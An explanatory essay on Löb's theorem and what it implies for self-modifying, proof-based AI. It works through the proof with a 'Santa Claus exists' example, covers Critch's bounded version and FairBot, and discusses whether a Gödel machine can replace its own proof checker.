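# Löb's theorem and the self-modifying AI that trusts its own proofs

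## Why an AI that rewrites itself needs a view of its own reasoning

A seed AI improves itself by rewriting its own program, including the parts that do the reasoning, so it has to judge how good that reasoning is. Researchers have often modelled such an AI as one that acts only on what it can prove. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, makes this judgment hard for that kind of AI to state, because it limits what a formal system can prove about the truth of its own theorems.

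Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "seed AI." *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applies it to any AI with full access to its own source code, from an infant system that blindly mutates bits of its code to a mature one that can change any byte of memory it can access.

An ordinary program doesn't have to judge its own design, because a programmer replaces the parts that work badly. A seed AI replaces its own parts, so Yudkowsky concluded that a feature of the design lasts only if the AI's picture of itself includes the feature and the AI's current goals give a reason to keep it. If someone swaps its fast sorting routine for a slow one, the AI will swap it back once it notices. If a programmer adds code that makes the AI believe the sky is green whatever its cameras show, a young system will go on believing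 it, but a system mature enough to examine its own beliefs will find the anomaly and correct it. Early on, the reason for keeping a feature may be only that the programmers say so, and Yudkowsky expected the AI or the programmers to fill in a proper reason later.

An AI that rewrites itself can also rewrite the part of its program that produces beliefs. That part takes up memory and running time, and there are always other ways to write it, so the AI needs a reason to keep the version it has.

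That reason also has to be fairly general. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent able to predict in detail what a smarter successor will do would already be as smart as the successor. So the agent cannot approve the successor by checking its future decisions one at a time, and has to reason abstractly about what kind of reasoner it is. Fallenstein and Soares study this with agents that rely on formal proof. They doubt that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defend the model as the best formal one available for this kind of abstract reasoning. Some computer scientists do want proofs in working systems. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification, and argues that progress in verification and large language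 models makes the idea worth revisiting.

### Proofs, and sentences about proofs

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a program can check mechanically. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA has a symbol S for "the next number after", so 1 is short for S0 and 2 for SS0. Two of its axioms deal with addition:

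- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)

A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts with the left side written as S0 + S0. The axiom for successors turns this into S(S0 + 0), and the axiom for zero turns that into SS0, which is 2. A reader can check this proof by comparing each line with the rules, without understanding numbers.

PA can also express facts about proofs, even though its sentences concern only numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how in 1931 by giving every symbol a code number and combining the codes so that a whole proof becomes one very large number. "The number n codes a proof of P" is then a claim about arithmetic, like "n is divisible by 7", only much longer. The provability statement □P is the sentence "there exists a number that codes a proof of P in this system".

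PA proves 1 + 1 = 2 by the short derivation above. It also proves □(1 + 1 = 2), because the derivation has a code number, checking that number is a finite calculation, and PA can carry out any finite calculation. In the same way, PA proves □P for every sentence P that it proves.

Three statements are easy to confuse here. "1 + 1 = 2" is a sentence about numbers. □(1 + 1 = 2) is a different sentence of PA, meaning that a proof of the first exists. "PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2" is a statement about PA made from outside it. Readers of *AI reflection problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, confused these more than once while trying to say what a self-modifying AI should believe, and some of their proposed fixes failed as a result.

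A proof system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as follows: no sufficiently strong, axiomatizable and consistent theory can prove its own consistency. ("Axiomatizable" means, roughly, that a program can list the axioms.) Peano arithmetic (PA) therefore cannot prove that PA is consistent, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA does not cause a contradiction, even though the axiom is false. An AI that relied on the enlarged system would never reach a contradiction, but some of what it proved would be false.

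Soundness is what an AI that acts on its proofs would like to have. PA cannot state its own soundness in a single sentence, because arithmetic has no formula that means "is true" for all arithmetical sentences. It can only state it piecemeal, with one sentence for each P:

□P → P

The formula □P → P means "if I can prove P, then P". Logicians call it an instance of the reflection principle; here it is called the self-trust implication. Some instances are harmless. When P is "1 + 1 = 2", PA proves □P → P simply because it proves P. When P is "1 = 2", the implication amounts to "there is no proof that 1 = 2". This is the statement that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

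### Approving of oneself is not the same as being right

An agent is reflectively consistent if, on examining its own way of reasoning and deciding, it sees no reason to replace it. In his July 2008 essay *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky warned that this consistency is "not a special warrant of trustworthiness". He compared it to agreement between maps. Five accurate maps of the same city will agree with each other, but so will a map drawn from imagination and four copies of it. In his view, an AI rewriting its code is trying to get good results as it currently understands them, and if it does this persistently, it will end up reflectively consistent as a side effect.

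Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee the killings and does not want them. For the same reason, a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that cares only about the number of paperclips, would refuse a pill that made it stop caring about paperclips. Both are reflectively consistent, even though their goals are very different.

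Ways of forming beliefs can show the same pattern. Suppose a reasoner expects every past regularity to reverse. Its predictions have nearly always failed, so by its own rule it has an excellent reason to expect them to succeed from now on. An agent's approval of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence to an outsider that the reasoning is good. The argument for self-trust concerns what an agent must believe to have a reason to keep working as it does, and it cannot show that the agent is correct.

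### The argument for self-trust

Suppose a seed AI runs a pumping station and opens a valve only after proving P, the sentence "The pressure will stay below the limit." It then proves P and opens the valve.

The AI can also observe that it works this way. It can see from its source code that the valve opened because the prover, the part of the program that searches for proofs, output P. Yudkowsky argued that an AI should treat the transistors inside itself just as it would treat transistors in its surroundings. The prover is then one more mechanism at the pumping station, and the AI can ask whether the prover's output is related to the pressure, as it would ask about a pressure gauge.

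Suppose the AI sees no connection between its prover's output and what is true. One proposed rewrite would delete the prover and open valves at random, which would save electricity. Another would install a prover that accepts every sentence at once, so that the station never has to wait for a proof. The AI would have no reason to reject either. It would also have no reason to install a copy of itself at a second station and let the copy act on what it proves. To have a reason to keep its prover, or to let copies use it, an agent must treat "my procedure yielded P" as evidence for P.

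An agent gains nothing from proving more theorems unless it has some view of how theorems relate to the truth. In October 2004, in a mailing-list post titled *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky discussed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite will be an improvement. He noted that an inconsistent system can prove more than a consistent one, and may even prove everything. He refused to call that power unless somebody could show that the system tends to prove true and useful things in preference to others.

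A commenter on *AI reflection problem* suggested avoiding the problem with a two-layer design. An outer program searches for proofs and uses them to rewrite an inner program, which acts in the world. The outer program never rewrites itself, so it never needs to reason about its own prover. The commenter thought this would keep most of the benefit, because the outer program can make the inner one self-modifying. But the design avoids the problem only for the outer program. If the inner program modifies itself based on proofs, it is in the same position as the AI at the pumping station. The commenter also conceded that the design treats programs as if they existed outside the physical world, so the inner program could wreck the hardware that the outer one runs on without either program having taken that risk into account. Another participant asked whether fixing this would force the outer program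 to reason about itself after all. It probably would, since a program that protects its own hardware has to represent what the hardware is for.

A philosopher may also object that this is circular, because the AI uses its reasoning to assess that same reasoning. Yudkowsky accepted the loop but denied that it was vicious. He argued that if induction works, an agent should use it at full strength, even to judge whether induction works. He also argued that if nobody would want an AI to delete its capacity for induction, a philosophy that calls induction unjustifiable is wrong somewhere. But he did not accept "because I believe it works" as an answer to why induction works, and he admitted that he had not formalized the difference between a permissible loop and plain circular logic. This is a large gap, because an AI that runs on formal proofs needs that formalization.

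### How much trust the argument supports

"Counts in favour of P" is vague, and an agent could hold it in three quite different strengths.

The weakest form of trust is to accept a proof one has checked. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* starts from this ordinary case, in which someone shows us a proof of a sentence in Peano arithmetic (PA) and we believe the sentence. A formal system can do the same. For any particular number n and sentence P, PA proves "if n codes a PA proof of P, then P". If n does code a proof of P, then PA proves P, and the implication follows. If it doesn't, PA can prove that by calculation, and the implication is true because its first half is false.

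Accepting □P → P for every P is a far bigger commitment, because it covers proofs that nobody has looked at. PA can validate each proof separately and still be unable to prove the general statement that covers them all. An AI considering a copy of itself needs the general statement, because the copy will act on proofs it has yet to find. A participant in *AI reflection problem* objected that being able to validate any given proof does not help if the decision to self-modify depends on all possible proofs.

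The remaining option is to raise one's probability for P. People adjust their beliefs when they learn something about their own reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that the doctor has not slept for 36 hours. The doctor has learned nothing new about the patient but now has a reason to be less sure of the diagnosis. Evidence that one is reliable should likewise be a reason to be more sure.

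Probability theory makes this exact. Write E for "my procedure yielded P". Learning E raises the probability of P just in case E is more likely when P is true than when P is false:

Pr(E | P) > Pr(E | not P)

Suppose the AI at the pumping station initially assigns P a probability of 50 per cent. Its prover would output P nine times in ten if P were true, and one time in a hundred if P were false. On seeing that output, the AI should raise its probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or about 99 per cent. If the prover were equally likely to output P in both cases, the AI would stay at 50 per cent and would lose nothing by deleting the prover.

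The argument for self-trust supports only this inequality. A prover that is wrong once in a thousand times is still well worth keeping, and nothing at the pumping station required it to be right about every sentence. Mathematicians treat their own foundations in much the same way. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* notes that there is plenty of empirical evidence, but no proof, that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent.

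*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* goes further and argues that every agent must believe its logic is sound to apply its conclusions with confidence. This seems too strong, since believing that the logic is highly reliable would give the agent enough confidence. The essay places the belief outside the logic, as something the agent holds about its proof system but cannot prove within it. That may well describe human mathematicians, but if an agent decides only by proof, such a belief can't affect its decisions until somebody adds a rule for acting on it.

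A proof-based agent that reasons in PA can't assign a sentence a probability of 99 per cent. It can only prove the sentence, refute it or do neither. Suppose a designer wants the agent to use its confidence in its own prover as a premise, say in a proof that a copy will run the second station safely. The natural way to write that confidence down is □P → P for every P, where □P means that P is provable in the same system that contains the implication. But this replaces the claim that proofs are good evidence with the claim that they are never wrong. Yudkowsky described the human version of the mistake in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (2008): "You'll start believing any damn thing that you think, just because you thought it." This literally happens in a system that contains PA, because by Löb's theorem a system that proves □P → P also proves P, whether or not P is true.

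## Löb's construction, worked through with "Santa Claus exists"

The proof of Löb's theorem adapts a paradox that the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. The version in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, appears to prove that Santa Claus exists. Let S be this sentence:

If S is true, then Santa Claus exists.

To prove an "if" sentence, we usually suppose the first half and derive the second. So suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists. We supposed that S is true, so Santa Claus exists. We have derived the second half of S from the first, which proves S without any supposition. Since S is true, Santa Claus exists.

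The argument uses no facts about Santa Claus, so it works for any conclusion. In Inference (2021), the philosopher Graham Priest uses "Julius Caesar was a frog" and adds that nobody ought to be able to prove even "Julius Caesar was Roman" this way.

Logicians usually blame Curry's paradox on the free exchange of "S is true" for S, which they say can fail when S is itself about truth. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it has no formula that means "is true". But it does have one that means "is provable", and Löb used that in Curry's argument instead. Someone who accepts that S is true can assert S, but a proof system cannot always derive S from □S ("S is provable"), or □S from S. Löb's argument therefore needs an extra premise, the self-trust implication, to reach its conclusion.

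### What the proof needs

Suppose an AI reasons in a proof system that contains Peano arithmetic (PA) and some vocabulary and axioms for the outside world. The AI at the pumping station would need these to state anything about pressure. Let P be the sentence "Santa Claus exists" in that vocabulary, and let □ mean "provable in this whole system".

The proof relies on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave an early version in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later simplified it. For all sentences A and B:

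- Necessitation: if the system proves A, then it proves □A.
- Distribution: the system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Inner necessitation: the system proves □A → □□A.

Necessitation holds because the system can check any particular proof by calculation. Distribution holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line, and PA can prove that this always works. Inner necessitation holds because the system can itself carry out the argument for necessitation. Writing out that argument in full takes about a dozen pages, and the textbook omits it.

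Necessitation applies only to a sentence that the system has already proved. It is easy to confuse with the formula A → □A ("if A is true, then A is provable"), which PA does not prove for every A.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma supplies one. For any formula C(x) about a number x, there is a sentence B such that the system proves

B ↔ C(⌜B⌝)

where ⌜B⌝ is the code number of B. In words, B is equivalent to "the sentence with B's code number has property C".

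Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, built his sentence by substitution, and the same trick works in English. Start with this formula:

If the system proves the result of putting the number x into formula number x, then Santa Claus exists.

Like every formula, it has a code number. Say the number is 5,000 (a real one would be far larger). Now put 5,000 in place of x:

If the system proves the result of putting the number 5,000 into formula number 5,000, then Santa Claus exists.

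Formula number 5,000 is the one we started with, so putting 5,000 into it produces the sentence we have just written. The sentence therefore refers to itself without using the word "this". Call it L. The system can do the substitution too, so it proves

L ↔ (□L → P)

### The proof

The proof below assumes that the system proves □P → P, where P is "Santa Claus exists". It follows the textbook's proof, and the system proves every line.

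1. L ↔ (□L → P). The diagonal lemma gives us L, which amounts to "if L has a proof, Santa Claus exists".
2. L → (□L → P). This is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → P)). The system has proved line 2, so by necessitation it proves that line 2 has a proof.
4. □L → □(□L → P). By distribution, if L has a proof, then so does "if L has a proof, Santa Claus exists".
5. □L → (□□L → □P). By distribution again, if L has a proof, and "L has a proof" has a proof too, then "Santa Claus exists" has a proof.
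6. □L → □□L. By inner necessitation, if L has a proof, then "L has a proof" has one too.
7. □L → □P. Combining lines 5 and 6, if L has a proof, then "Santa Claus exists" has a proof.
8. **□P → P. This is the assumption, and the only line that uses self-trust.** If "Santa Claus exists" has a proof, then Santa Claus exists.
9. □L → P. Combining lines 7 and 8, if L has a proof, then Santa Claus exists.
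10. L. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the system can prove the left-hand side.
11. □L. The system has proved L, so by necessitation it proves that L has a proof.
12. P. By lines 9 and 11, Santa Claus exists.

The steps through line 7 require no self-trust. PA proves □L → □P for every P, which is harmless because it only connects the existence of one proof with the existence of another. Line 8 moves from claims about proofs to the claim that Santa Claus exists. It needs only the self-trust implication for P, □P → P, so a system that has this implication for no other sentence will still prove P.

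A program can find the proof without any evidence about P. It could generate every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each is a proof, and it would eventually reach this one. It could find the proof more quickly by filling in a template, since the twelve lines are the same for every P. If P is "The pressure will stay below the limit", the AI at the pumping station can prove P and open the valve without reading the pressure gauge. If it has the implication for every sentence, it can also prove "The pressure will not stay below the limit", and its system is inconsistent.

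Adding a true self-trust implication as an axiom can make it false. Suppose Santa Claus does not exist and the original system has no proof that he does. Then "if this system proves that Santa Claus exists, he exists" is true of that system, because its first half is false. If we then add the corresponding sentence as an axiom, with □ referring to the enlarged system, the enlarged system proves that Santa Claus exists. The first half is now true and the second half is still false, so the axiom is false.

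### Why an assumption is not enough

Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) ends with a puzzle that tests whether the reader has followed the proof. Löb's theorem lets us prove P whenever we have □P → P. A standard result of logic, the deduction theorem, tells us that if assuming H allows us to prove F, then H → F is a theorem. Putting these together seems to give

(□P → P) → P

for every P. But if P has no proof, then □P is false, so □P → P is true, and P follows. Every sentence without a proof would be true. There is no proof that 2 = 1, so 2 = 1.

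The mistake is at line 11. Löb's theorem requires the system to prove □P → P. If we assume it instead, line 10 depends on that assumption, and we have not shown that the system proves L without it. We therefore cannot use necessitation to get from L to □L.

The same gap allows a safe kind of trust. Suppose a designer adds to PA the axiom "if PA proves P, then P" for every P. Here □ refers to provability in the original PA. The new system can prove L using these axioms, but it doesn't follow that PA can, so the argument again stops at line 10. If PA is sound, the new system is sound as well. But the new axioms cover only proofs in PA, not proofs in the new system, which is a problem for an agent building a successor that reasons with the same axioms.

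### Consistency, and Henkin's question

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let P be the contradiction "1 = 2", so that □P → P is the statement that the system is consistent. If the system proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 1 = 2, so it is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and this proof is shorter for readers who already accept Gödel's. Suppose a system proves □P → P, where P is "Santa Claus exists", and add "Santa Claus does not exist" as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that the original system has no proof of P. It can also prove that if the original system has no proof of P, adding the new axiom causes no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "Santa Claus does not exist" to the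 original system produces a contradiction, the original system proves that Santa Claus exists.

Gödel already knew that full self-trust was impossible. *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) quotes his 1933 remark that no formal system containing arithmetic can prove □P → P for every sentence P, because the case where P is a contradiction would give a proof of the system's own consistency. This left open whether a system could prove the implication for a narrower set of sentences, such as statements about pressure. Löb's theorem shows that it can do so only for sentences it can already prove.

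Löb was working on a different question. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and shown that a consistent system cannot prove it. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that expresses its own provability:

H ↔ □H

The system proves H, although this isn't obvious from the sentence itself. One half of the equivalence is □H → H, and because the system proves that half, it also proves H by Löb's theorem.

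Georg Kreisel had replied in 1953 that the answer depended on which formula one used for "provable". He accepted a formula as expressing provability if the system proves it of exactly the sentences the system can prove. This allows strange choices, such as "x has a proof, and x is not this particular sentence", where the exception is chosen so that the resulting version of H is refutable. Henkin objected in a review that such formulas do not express provability, even if they pick out the same sentences. Löb didn't have to settle what "express" means, because his theorem covers every formula that meets the derivability conditions.

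According to Halbach and Visser, an early version of Löb's paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee. Löb also credits the referee with suggesting the English paradox at the end of the paper, "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), it doesn't use the word "not".

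An AI designer might try to avoid the theorem by choosing an unusual formula for provability. One candidate, due to the logician J. Barkley Rosser, means roughly "there is a proof of P, and no proof of not-P with a smaller code number". In a consistent system this picks out exactly the provable sentences, and PA can prove that no contradiction is provable in this sense. Distribution or inner necessitation must therefore fail, since otherwise Gödel's theorem would apply. An agent that described its own proofs this way would lose some ordinary reasoning about them, such as the step from "I can prove A, and I can prove that A implies B" to "I can prove B". Weakening the conditions slightly doesn't help much either. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) proves a form of Löb's theorem from a weaker version of inner necessitation.

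PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself. For every P, it proves

□(□P → P) → □P

An AI reasoning in PA can therefore work out that if it could prove the self-trust implication for P, it could prove P. This formula is the main axiom of a logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes Robert Solovay's 1976 theorem that GL captures everything PA can prove about □ in statements that combine it only with words like "and", "not" and "if". A program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, but no program can do this for PA.

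### Three misreadings

Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove about its own reliability, but it does not show that PA is unreliable, because a system can be sound without proving that it is. If everything PA proves is true, then every instance of □P → P is true, including the instance for "1 = 2", but PA cannot prove most of them. People who are convinced that PA is sound can add its consistency as a new axiom. They then have the same reason to accept the consistency of the enlarged system, which that system cannot prove either, so they can repeat the step indefinitely.

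Priest finds this unsatisfactory. Since the implications are true, he thinks we should expect some axiom system for arithmetic to prove them all. He points to systems that do, in which every arithmetical truth is a theorem. These systems are inconsistent, but in their logic a contradiction does not imply everything. Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and A → B to B, does not hold in general in them. They show that Löb's theorem depends on ordinary logic. They would be an awkward basis for an agent that acts on proofs, since the agent would need another rule for when it proves both a sentence and its negation.

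PA proves □P → P exactly when it proves P. If PA proves □P → P, then it proves P by Löb's theorem. The converse is trivial, because a system that proves P can also prove that any statement implies P. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was open when he wrote. Someone with no opinion on the hypothesis would still agree that if PA proves it, it is true. But PA can't prove that implication unless it also proves the hypothesis. The restriction applies to true sentences too. PA can state the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true result in combinatorics, but can't prove it, so PA also can't prove that the theorem is true if PA proves it.

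The last misreading confuses the implication with the rule that lets us infer P from a proof of □P. The rule resembles self-trust but is much weaker. If PA proves □P, then □P is true because PA is sound, so PA already proves P. Adding the rule to PA therefore gives no new theorems.

The difference matters at line 7 of Löb's proof, where the system has proved □L → □P. Combining this with the implication □P → P gives □L → P. The rule applies only once the system has proved □P itself, and at line 7 the system has proved only that □P follows from □L, so with the rule alone the proof can't continue.

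In a system that proves or refutes every sentence, the rule would give us □P → P. The system would either prove □P, in which case the rule yields P and the implication follows, or refute □P, in which case the implication holds because its first half is false. PA isn't such a system, because if it is sound, it neither proves nor refutes □(1 = 2).

The rule isn't safe in every consistent system, either. If PA is consistent, so is the system made by adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA. But that system proves its own inconsistency, □(1 = 2), and the rule would then let it infer 1 = 2. A designer who gives an AI this rule is relying on the system to prove that a proof exists only when one does, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee that.

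### Proofs of limited length

A real AI has limited memory and will never find a proof of more than, say, a billion characters. Perhaps it only needs to trust proofs up to that length. Write □ₙP for "there is a proof of P with at most n characters". For any fixed n and any P, PA proves

□ₙP → P

There are only finitely many strings of n characters or fewer, and PA can check them one at a time, just as it can validate any single proof.

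So PA has this limited kind of self-trust. But checking every string is impractical, because with 50 symbols there are already about 100 quadrillion strings of ten characters. Cleverer proofs can be much shorter, but PA still needs a separate one for each n. Unless PA proves P, it can't prove □ₙP → P for all n at once, because every proof has some length and so that statement is equivalent to □P → P.

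Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs in which the sentence can change along with the limit. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "a controller with k bytes of memory will keep the pressure below the limit". Let f(k) be the maximum length of the proofs that we want to trust about p(k). The theorem has the following form:

- Suppose the system proves that, for all k, □p(k) → p(k), where □ covers only proofs of at most f(k) characters.
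- Then there is some number K such that the system proves p(k) for all k greater than K.

If an AI proves in general that short proofs about its controllers are reliable, it will therefore also prove that every sufficiently large controller is safe, regardless of what those controllers do.

The proof follows Löb's but also tracks proof lengths in characters. It starts with a sentence L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g is chosen to be well below f. Joining two proofs adds only a constant number of characters. Inner necessitation adds more, because a proof that some proof exists can be longer than the proof itself. Critch writes E(n) for the length needed to prove that a proof of n characters exists. Near the end, the system has a proof of fixed length that L(k) holds for all large k. Substituting a particular k into the last line gives a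 proof of L(k) and adds about log k characters. Once k is large enough, this proof fits within g(k) characters, so p(k) follows.

For this to work, f(k) has to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. This is a weak requirement. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers, in which case any f(k) that grows faster than log k is enough.

The same kind of counting limits how short a proof of □ₙP → P can be for a single sentence P. Suppose E(n) is proportional to n, and PA has a proof of □ₙP → P that is very short compared with n. Then Löb's construction fits within n characters, and PA proves P. So if PA can't prove P, for large n any proof of □ₙP → P must be at least some fixed fraction of n characters long. An AI can establish in advance that its proofs of P are reliable up to a certain length, but the work grows with that length, and the AI has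 to start again whenever it gets enough memory to find longer proofs.

Bounded proofs can also make Löb's theorem useful. Critch considers a game in which two programs read each other's source code and then either cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since formalized such games in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs. Critch's program FairBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both cooperate if k is large enough. One would expect both searches to fail, since each program seems to be waiting for the other, and Critch and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all got the answer wrong at first. FairBot's code guarantees that if it finds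 a proof that its copy cooperates, it will cooperate too. Since the two are identical, PA can prove "if there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, they cooperate" for all k at once, and the bounded theorem then implies that they cooperate when k is large enough. The implication is true here because the program was written to make it true, whereas no program can make Santa Claus exist by finding a proof that he does.

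## A Gödel machine that wants to replace its proof checker

Critch's programs use proofs to choose one move in a game, while the Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, uses them to decide whether to rewrite itself. It can replace any part of its own code, including its proof checker, once it has proved that the replacement is useful. In October 2004 Yudkowsky argued on the mailing list SL4 that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such a machine adopting a new proof checker. Other members of the list proposed ways round the problem, and LessWrong readers discussed these proposals again in 2011.

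### How the machine works

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* gives the example of a robot that needs at least a litre of gasoline an hour and searches unfamiliar ground for hidden fuel depots. The robot's reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends after 100 years, or sooner if it runs out of fuel or falls off a cliff.

Its initial software has two parts. A problem solver drives the robot, and any ordinary learning algorithm will do for this, even a poor one. Alongside it, a proof searcher looks for better software. The searcher starts from axioms that cover:

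- the hardware, and how each instruction changes the memory
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself
- the environment, as far as the designer knows it, with probabilities for the rest
- the rewards, and the costs of acting and computing
- the utility function, which here is the expected total reward from now until the end of the robot's life
- arithmetic and probability theory

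The search then goes as follows:

1. The searcher runs many short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each can write a candidate replacement for the robot's software and try to build a proof about it. The searcher works in phases and gives more time to techniques that the designer considered more probable. In phase i, a technique with probability p gets up to 2ⁱ × p steps, so a technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10.
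2. A technique can add a line to its proof only by calling one of a few built-in instructions. One copies in an axiom, another applies an inference rule to earlier lines, and a third records the contents of part of the memory, such as a reading from the fuel gauge. A technique has no way to insert an invalid line, so these instructions act as the proof checker.
3. When a technique asks for a check, the machine looks at the last line of the proof. For some time t in the near future, that line must state that u(switch at t) > u(carry on at t), where u is the utility.
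4. If the line has this form and t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and runs the replacement, which can overwrite all of the software, including the searcher and the checker.

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, switching to a rewrite that passes this test has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another replacement. This follows because running the current software includes continuing the search, so the utility of keeping that software already accounts for anything the search might find later. If a much better replacement were likely to turn up soon, the machine couldn't prove that switching now is worth more. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed rule, with ≥ in place of >, that lets the machine make any change it can prove will do no harm.

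The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore an improvement if its axioms are too weak to prove the improvement useful, or if the proof would take too much time or memory.

The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the argument needs them to be sound, at least in what they imply about utility. If consistent axioms misdescribe the fuel gauge, for example, the robot may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful and carry it out.

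### What a new checker requires

Schmidhuber suggests that some rewrites of the searcher may be easy to justify. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, the machine might prove that the speedup is worth the brief time it takes to make the rewrite, without calculating any utilities exactly.

Yudkowsky disagreed about rewrites of this kind. He argued that before the machine can switch to a new proof checker, it must prove that if the checker accepts P, then P.

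Suppose the robot considers a checker that applies the same axioms and rules twice as fast. After the switch, the new checker will accept a proof that some further rewrite is useful, and the robot will carry out that rewrite. To show that the switch is useful, the robot therefore has to reason about rewrites it has not yet found. Schmidhuber counts this as a strength of the design, since any proof that a rewrite is useful also covers the later rewrites it affects. But the obvious way to prove that the switch is useful is to show that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Both checkers use the same axioms, so this amounts to proving □P → P for every P, and by Löb's theorem a system that proves this also proves every P, including "Software that drives off the cliff is more useful than the current software."

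The global optimality theorem doesn't help the robot. Schmidhuber proves it from outside the machine by assuming that the axioms are consistent, and if they are, the robot can't prove their consistency.

The robot's limited lifetime doesn't help much either. It only needs to trust proofs short enough to read in 100 years, but proving that it can trust even these could take much of the work the faster checker was meant to save.

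### Checkers that accept the same proofs

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that Yudkowsky was requiring the machine to prove too much. Goertzel thought it need only prove that if the new checker accepts P, then either P is true or the old checker would have accepted P. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, proposed a similar condition. He pointed out that the new prover is needed for its speed, not for new theorems, so the machine need only prove that the new prover and the current one will prove the same theorems.

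Both conditions avoid Löb's theorem because the machine can meet them by comparing two programs, without having to assert that anything either program accepts is true. Designers of theorem-proving software already use a method like this. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* describes one way to add an inference rule to such software. The user proves inside the existing system that the code for the new rule is correct, then adds the code. But here a person has already decided that the software is worth using.

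Under Schmidhuber's rule, a Gödel machine can replace its proof checker only after proving that the change has higher utility. Faster software is not always better. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine whose problem solver keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of a nasty electric shock. New software that does the same thing twice as fast would deliver the shocks twice as fast. So to prove that a faster checker is useful, the machine has to assume that the current one works. If the designer writes that assumption into the axioms, Löb's theorem becomes a problem again.

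Yudkowsky's reply seems right for a checker that approves rewrites, though speed is enough for some other tasks. Another of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that tries to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify the first such proof. A problem solver that finds the same proof sooner earns more, and the machine can establish this without assuming that the proof's conclusion is true. But a faster prover for approving rewrites benefits the machine only if the rewrites it approves are useful.

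Schmidhuber's relaxed rule doesn't make Wei Dai's proposal work. The rule allows the machine to install a checker that behaves identically to the old one, down to the timing of each step, because the utility is then the same. If the new checker is faster, the machine will carry out different rewrites at different times, and it must prove that this does no harm.

### A separate test for checkers

Yudkowsky then sketched his own repair. When the machine rewrites anything other than the checker, it must prove that the change raises expected utility, and it may assume that the checker accepts only correct theorems, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this assumption was safe. When it rewrites the checker, it can ignore utility and must prove only that the new version accepts nothing the old one would have rejected.

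With this repair, the machine can no longer judge every part of itself by the same standard. The designer also has to fix some parts permanently, such as the interface between the checker and everything else. Yudkowsky noted that this would weaken Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can modify itself fully, which Schmidhuber (2009) continued to make. The repair would also need new mathematics, because the formal system would have to contain a complete copy of itself. Yudkowsky had not worked this out and warned that the idea might have a catastrophic flaw.

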